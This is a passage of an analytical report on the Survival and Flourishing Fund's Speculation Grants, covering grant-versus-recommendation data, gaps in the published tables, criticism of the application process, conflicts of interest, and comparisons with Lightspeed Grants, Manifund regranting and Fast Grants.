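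Organisations that accepted a pledge also got a boost in the S-Process calculation, because the software counted the outside money they would have to attract. A large recommendation with a pledge is therefore weaker evidence of the Recommenders' enthusiasm than a cash recommendation of the same size.

Of the $7.67 million in Speculation Grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had already distributed about $6.74 million when it announced the results. Another $0.88 million depended on matching donations, and about $0.05 million was pending payment.

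Seven grants exceeded the recommendation, by $589,911 in total. Five were among the 22 grants of more than $100,000, and two were among the 60 smaller ones. The difference is largely due to grant size, since a $10,000 grant can exceed a recommendation only if the round recommends less than $10,000. The round still recommended some funding for most of the seven. It would have given the Secure AI Project almost three-quarters of its $520,000, and it recommended $202,000 for the researcher James Payor, who had received $210,000.

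The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is the clearest case of a lasting disagreement between Speculators and Recommenders. It received $260,000 in Speculation Grants in 2024, when its recommendation in the main round was $53,000, and $235,000 in 2025, when its recommendation was $85,000. At least one Speculator evidently valued the institute far more than two successive groups of Recommenders did, which SFF's rules allow. The largest gap in 2024 was for the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab at the Australian National University, which received $480,000 from Speculators and a recommendation of $32,000.

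Recommenders can also disagree about a high recommendation. The 2025 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was more than twice the size of its Speculation Grant, but at least two Recommenders publicly disendorsed the recommendation.

### Gaps in the record

In 2025, 75 of the 82 Speculation Grants in the table (91%) were no larger than the amount the main round recommended. The table includes only organisations for which the round recommended money, so 91% may overstate the success rate. The number of organisations that Speculators funded and the Recommenders then turned down completely is not public. If there were 40, for example, the rate would be 75 out of 122, or 61%.

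SFF's excess figures have the same gap. The seven cases in the 2025 table add up to the $0.59 million that SFF reports, and the seven in the 2024 table add up to the $0.85 million. The totals for those rounds, including the $34.92 million for 2025, must therefore leave out grants to organisations with no recommendation. The program has probably spent more than the tables for its rounds show, and a larger share of its money has probably gone to projects that the Recommenders did not want to fund.

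Nine of the 80 applications in the 2024 table have no Speculation Grant listed, although SFF had said that applications needed one. Eight of the nine had recommendations from the Fairness Track, a group of three Recommenders concerned with how AI affects disadvantaged people. These Recommenders may have whitelisted the applications, or SFF may have left the Speculation Grants out of the table. Six of the 88 rows in the 2025 table also list no Speculation Grant. The Oxford China Policy Lab's $13,645 grant appears in the tables for both the second half of 2022 and the second half of 2023, and may be a single grant listed twice.

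The tables also don't show how a Speculator's budget changed, because they omit the first-dollar values and the normalizer. The size of a recommendation is a poor substitute. Because of the $1 cap, the $20,000 grant to PIBBSS had a first-dollar value of at most $20,000, however much the round later recommended. With the normalizer of 3 from SFF's example, it would have returned at most $60,000 to the Speculator's budget. A $490,000 grant to RAND could return far more, even if the Recommenders valued each of its dollars less.

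SFF does not publish the date of each grant or the amount the applicant requested, and almost every entry gives the purpose as "general support". Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell which grants reached an organisation months before the main round's money and which a Speculator approved in the last two weeks to secure the applicant a place in that round.

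## How has the program been judged, and how does it compare with other fast funders?

Few people have published opinions of Speculation Grants, and nearly all of them have applied to SFF or worked in its process. They mostly like the quick grants and dislike the application form and the slow main round. Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation. The closest is *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), which sorts that year's recommendations by subject but does not cover what the money achieved. About $29 million of the $34.33 million went to work on AI.

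The Survival and Flourishing Fund would have little data to offer an evaluator. It says it generally does not track what grantees do after a grant, and it requires no reports from them, although the organization that pays the grant may ask for some.

### Speed and the application form

Austin Chen co-founded the charity Manifund, which has applied to SFF and acted as fiscal sponsor for other applicants. In his 2026 conversation with Habryka, Chen called the application the most complicated he had ever seen, but he said that Speculation Grants arrive fairly quickly and praised SFF for letting grantees spend the money as they see fit. Despite his experience with SFF, he had not realised that a good project might get, say, $50,000 without waiting for the main round.

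Habryka agreed about the form and said he had been trying to get it fixed for years. He complained that applicants must repeat their answers in several places and explain why they need money quickly even if they don't.

The most detailed criticism comes from a Recommender in the 2026 round, whom commenters call Zach. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, he wrote that the application is so long that it wastes applicants' time and deters promising projects. He also objected to the five months between the deadline and the funding decisions, though he noted that Speculators can fund some small projects sooner.

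Ethan Ashkie, the chief executive of SFC, replied under the post, pointing out that there is now a single form and that the question about urgency is optional. This answers part of Habryka's complaint, which fits the three forms of 2024 better than the current one. Ashkie also defended the form's length, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort applications, which would compete with careful ones for attention.

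That is a reasonable argument for the main round, but it is weaker for an organisation that needs $20,000 next month. Such an applicant has to write for two audiences, and the Recommenders may not read much of the application. Zach thought he had not read any application in full, and said that Recommenders often relied on AI summaries.

Opinions of the form also depend on what people are used to. One commenter familiar with US National Institutes of Health applications, which can run to over 100 pages, found SFF's much easier but still noticed many near-duplicate questions.

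*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* is more positive about SFF as a whole and credits it with funding most of the work that looks really useful. It makes one major request, a simpler way to give small amounts to individuals. Speculation Grants could in principle provide this, but an individual still needs a fiscal sponsor and must fill in the same form as an institute with 50 staff.

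### What a guaranteed place is worth

Speculators control entry to the main round, but they have not kept it small. According to Ashkie, Recommenders had about 200 proposals in 2026, up from about 120 in 2025. Zach wrote that SFF asked Recommenders to spend one hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in each from 0 to 4. That allows 18 to 24 seconds per application, and he said the task could not be done.

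Ashkie replied that Recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 proposals and divided the deeper investigations among themselves. Even so, a "guaranteed" place ensures very little attention, because an applicant whom a Speculator has admitted with a $10,000 grant still has to interest a Recommender in the first skim.

This also matters to the Speculators, because their budgets depend on the same Recommenders' figures. Zach thought that many Recommenders lacked experience or information and that some did not fully understand the functions they were drawing. He gave the example of a Recommender who had valued every applicant's funding at zero beyond $1.7 million and changed the figures after he objected. A mistake like that would hardly affect a Speculator's $50,000 grant, which is valued on the organisation's first dollars, but it would be a much bigger problem for the Speculator if nobody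 opened a promising application.

Zach expected most of his fellow Recommenders to be less pessimistic than he was. He judged SFF "substantially net-positive" unless it is crowding out something better, and guessed that its grants achieve over half of what a better system could with the same money. Another Recommender from the round endorsed his whole post in a comment.

Ashkie's figure of 120 proposals also allows a rough estimate of how often Recommenders reject the Speculators' choices completely. The 2025 results table has 88 rows, so about 32 proposals received no recommendation. If the usual 95% of proposals had a Speculation Grant, nearly all of those 32 did. The main round then recommended at least as much as the Speculators had given for about 75 of the 114 proposals with grants, or two-thirds. The share is 91% in the published table, which omits proposals that received no recommendation.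 The estimate relies on rounded inputs, but it is a better guide than the table alone.

### The block on advocacy groups

Habryka told Chen that about 25 advocacy organisations were expecting Speculation Grants in 2026 when SFF blocked all such grants to advocacy groups. He guessed that this held up between $3 million and $10 million, including one grant of $500,000. For comparison, Ashkie wrote that Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May of that year.

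Habryka said this defeated the purpose of the program and finally persuaded him to build a rival system. His account is not neutral, since he was seeking donors for that system at the time, co-designed SFF's process, and leads one of its grantees. But Zach independently said that confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to avoid spending a large share of the money on advocacy, had wasted evaluators' time.

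SFC has since explained its position in general terms. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC takes responsibility for the effects of grants it helps arrange, and it can refuse to handle one if the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. In 2026 it asked a panel of outside organisations about 30 to 35 proposed grants. SFC does not name these grants, but they may have included many of those Habryka described.

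SFC first told Speculators and Recommenders that the panel could approve or veto grants. It now says that this was a mistake, for which Ashkie takes responsibility, and that the panel only advises. SFC expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disruption.

This kind of check partly addresses the worry about harmful gambles, because someone other than the enthusiastic Speculator can review the risks. It also makes the program less dependable, because an organisation that relies on a Speculator's approval to hire staff may not receive the money.

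### Conflicts of interest

Several of the Speculators whom SFF names hold leading positions at organisations that have received Speculation Grants.

| Organisation | Named Speculator in a leading role | Round | Speculation Grant | Main round's recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Nate Soares | 2025 | $215,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | Oliver Habryka | 2025 | $150,000 | $1,311,000 |
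| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Deger Turan | 2025 | $65,000 | $750,000 |
| Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory lab | Seth Lazar | 2024 | $480,000 | $32,000 |

None of this shows that anyone funded their own organisation, and SFF's list of names does not give the dates people became Speculators. In three of the four cases, SFF recommended far more in the main round than the Speculators had given, so those grants look like good choices whoever made them.

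The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table also lists Lightcone as the receiving charity for four other projects, which together had $590,000 in Speculation Grants. Fiscal sponsors often keep a percentage to cover their costs, but the table does not show whether Lightcone did.

The only rule on conflicts of interest in SFF's description of the program is that Recommenders are recused from valuing their own Speculation Grants. This rule does not cover the earlier decision to approve a grant, and SFF does not say whether Speculators may approve grants to their employers, close colleagues or direct competitors of their organisations. SFF's separate instructions to Speculators may address this.

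Conflicts of interest can arise in the main round too. Two of the six Main Track Recommenders in 2025, Soares and Malo Bourgon, were leaders of MIRI, which received a $1.6 million recommendation. Only $46,000 of that came from the Main Track, and the rest came from the Freedom Track, which had different Recommenders. Soares and Bourgon could still have influenced the other Recommenders in discussion.

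SFC also has an advisory panel of nine organisations. Five are anonymous, and the other four are the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. All the named members except the Center for Human-Compatible AI received Speculation Grants in 2025, of $433,911, $200,000 and $130,000. SFC deliberately invited organisations it had funded or worked with, and wanted some that were active in the same areas as the proposed grants. Such organisations know the subject well, but they may also be judging their competitors for Tallinn's money. Only SFC's staff and the Funders see how each member responded.

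Habryka would probably accept some of these conflicts to get good judgement. He told Chen that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund, and that he prefers evaluators who are active in the field. AI safety is a small field, so these evaluators will often know the applicants or run organisations that also apply. That is a good reason to publish who approved each grant, so that outsiders can check the awkward cases and the experts can remain evaluators.

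### Three other fast funders

Lightspeed Grants is the program most similar to Speculation Grants. Lightcone Infrastructure opened it in June 2023, and Habryka presented it as an attempt to improve on the funds he had worked for, including SFF. He wrote that applying to existing funders was needlessly complicated, and that donors often caused further delay by waiting to see whether someone else would pay first.

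Lightspeed Grants told applicants that the form should take one or two hours and held weekly sessions where they could fill it in together. It accepted individuals without a fiscal sponsor and arranged one when necessary. About five evaluators allocated the money using a version of the S-Process, and Lightspeed promised answers within 60 days.

Applicants who needed money sooner could ask for a "venture grant" and get a response within 14 days. SFF's Speculators made these grants from their existing balances. The grants were later valued in the round, and the Speculators' budgets were adjusted accordingly. A Speculator could therefore spend their budget in two programs at once.

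The round had an initial budget of $5 million, but its recommendations totaled $9.62 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists more than 90 recipients, with amounts from $1,000 to $493,000. Many were individual researchers, the group that SFF finds hardest to serve. The list does not identify the venture grants, so it can't show how many applicants got an answer in 14 days.

Lightspeed held only one round. In 2026, Habryka told Chen he was planning a successor with about $10 million for its first round, and that he wanted to run it every quarter and eventually every month. With rounds that frequent, fewer organisations would need a Speculation Grant, and Speculators would find out much sooner how their grants had been valued. The successor may be Lightcone Commons. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers to share applications with Lightcone Commons for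 possible further funding.

Manifund's regranting program, which began in 2023 with about $2 million, also gives budgets to individuals. Most of these "regrantors" have other jobs in the field, and each can recommend a grant without a committee. Manifund checks the grant and can often send the money within a week or two.

Manifund differs from SFF mainly in being more open. Each Manifund project has a public page showing the application, the amount and the name of the regrantor, who usually explains the decision and any reservations. The standard headings for the explanation include conflicts of interest. Donors and the public can judge a regrantor by these explanations, but no formula sets the regrantor's next budget based on results.

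Fast Grants funded research on Covid-19. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu set it up in April 2020. Scientists could complete the application in under half an hour, and a panel of about 20 reviewers assessed it. The first applicants received decisions within 48 hours, and later ones within two weeks. The program gave out more than $50 million in over 260 grants.

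The organisers later surveyed the recipients. Of those who answered, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months. The scientists may have exaggerated out of gratitude, but SFF has published no comparable data about its own grantees.

| | Speculation Grants | Lightspeed Grants | Manifund regranting | Fast Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
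| Who decides | One Speculator, though SFF or SFC can object | About five evaluators, or one Speculator for a venture grant | One regrantor, after which Manifund checks the grant | A panel of scientists |
| Time to a decision | A few weeks to a month for most applicants | Up to 60 days, or 14 for a venture grant | Often a week or two | 48 hours at first, then up to two weeks |
| Money | Budgets of about $20 million in 2025 | $9.62 million | About $2 million at launch | Over $50 million |
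| What is published | Recipients and amounts | Recipients and amounts | Recipients, amounts, deciders and reasons | Recipients and projects |
| Do past choices change the decider's budget? | Yes, by formula | Yes, for venture grants | Not by formula | No |
| Status | Running | One round, in 2023 | Ran again in 2025 | Ended |

### What does the later valuation add?

A fast program does not need to value its grants later, since Fast Grants and Manifund were at least as quick as SFF without doing so. The valuation gives Tallinn a routine way to decide which Speculators to trust with more money without studying every record himself. Manifund's donors have to read the write-ups and decide for themselves.

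Valuing grants afterwards doesn't require a long application either. Lightspeed did it for its venture grants with a form that took an hour or two. SFF could probably ask for a short request first and the full application only when the main round opens, but it would then have to admit organisations on less information or ask Speculators to make a second decision.

SFF could publish Speculators' names and explanations and still use its valuation formula. Some Speculators might then leave or become less willing to fund unusual projects.

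These four programs can't show whether the valuation leads to better grants. A laboratory can often tell within months whether a Covid-19 test works, but a policy institute that hopes to reduce the risks of AI may not know for many years, if ever, whether it has succeeded. The Fast Grants survey recorded what recipients thought of the money, and SFF's formula records what a new group of evaluators thinks of an application, so neither measures results directly.

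A fairer test would compare SFF's grants with one another. SFF could find out what the organisations that Speculators funded in 2022 and 2023 did with the money, and check whether the grants that earned Speculators larger budgets turned out better than the rest. SFF would have to start tracking its grantees to do this.
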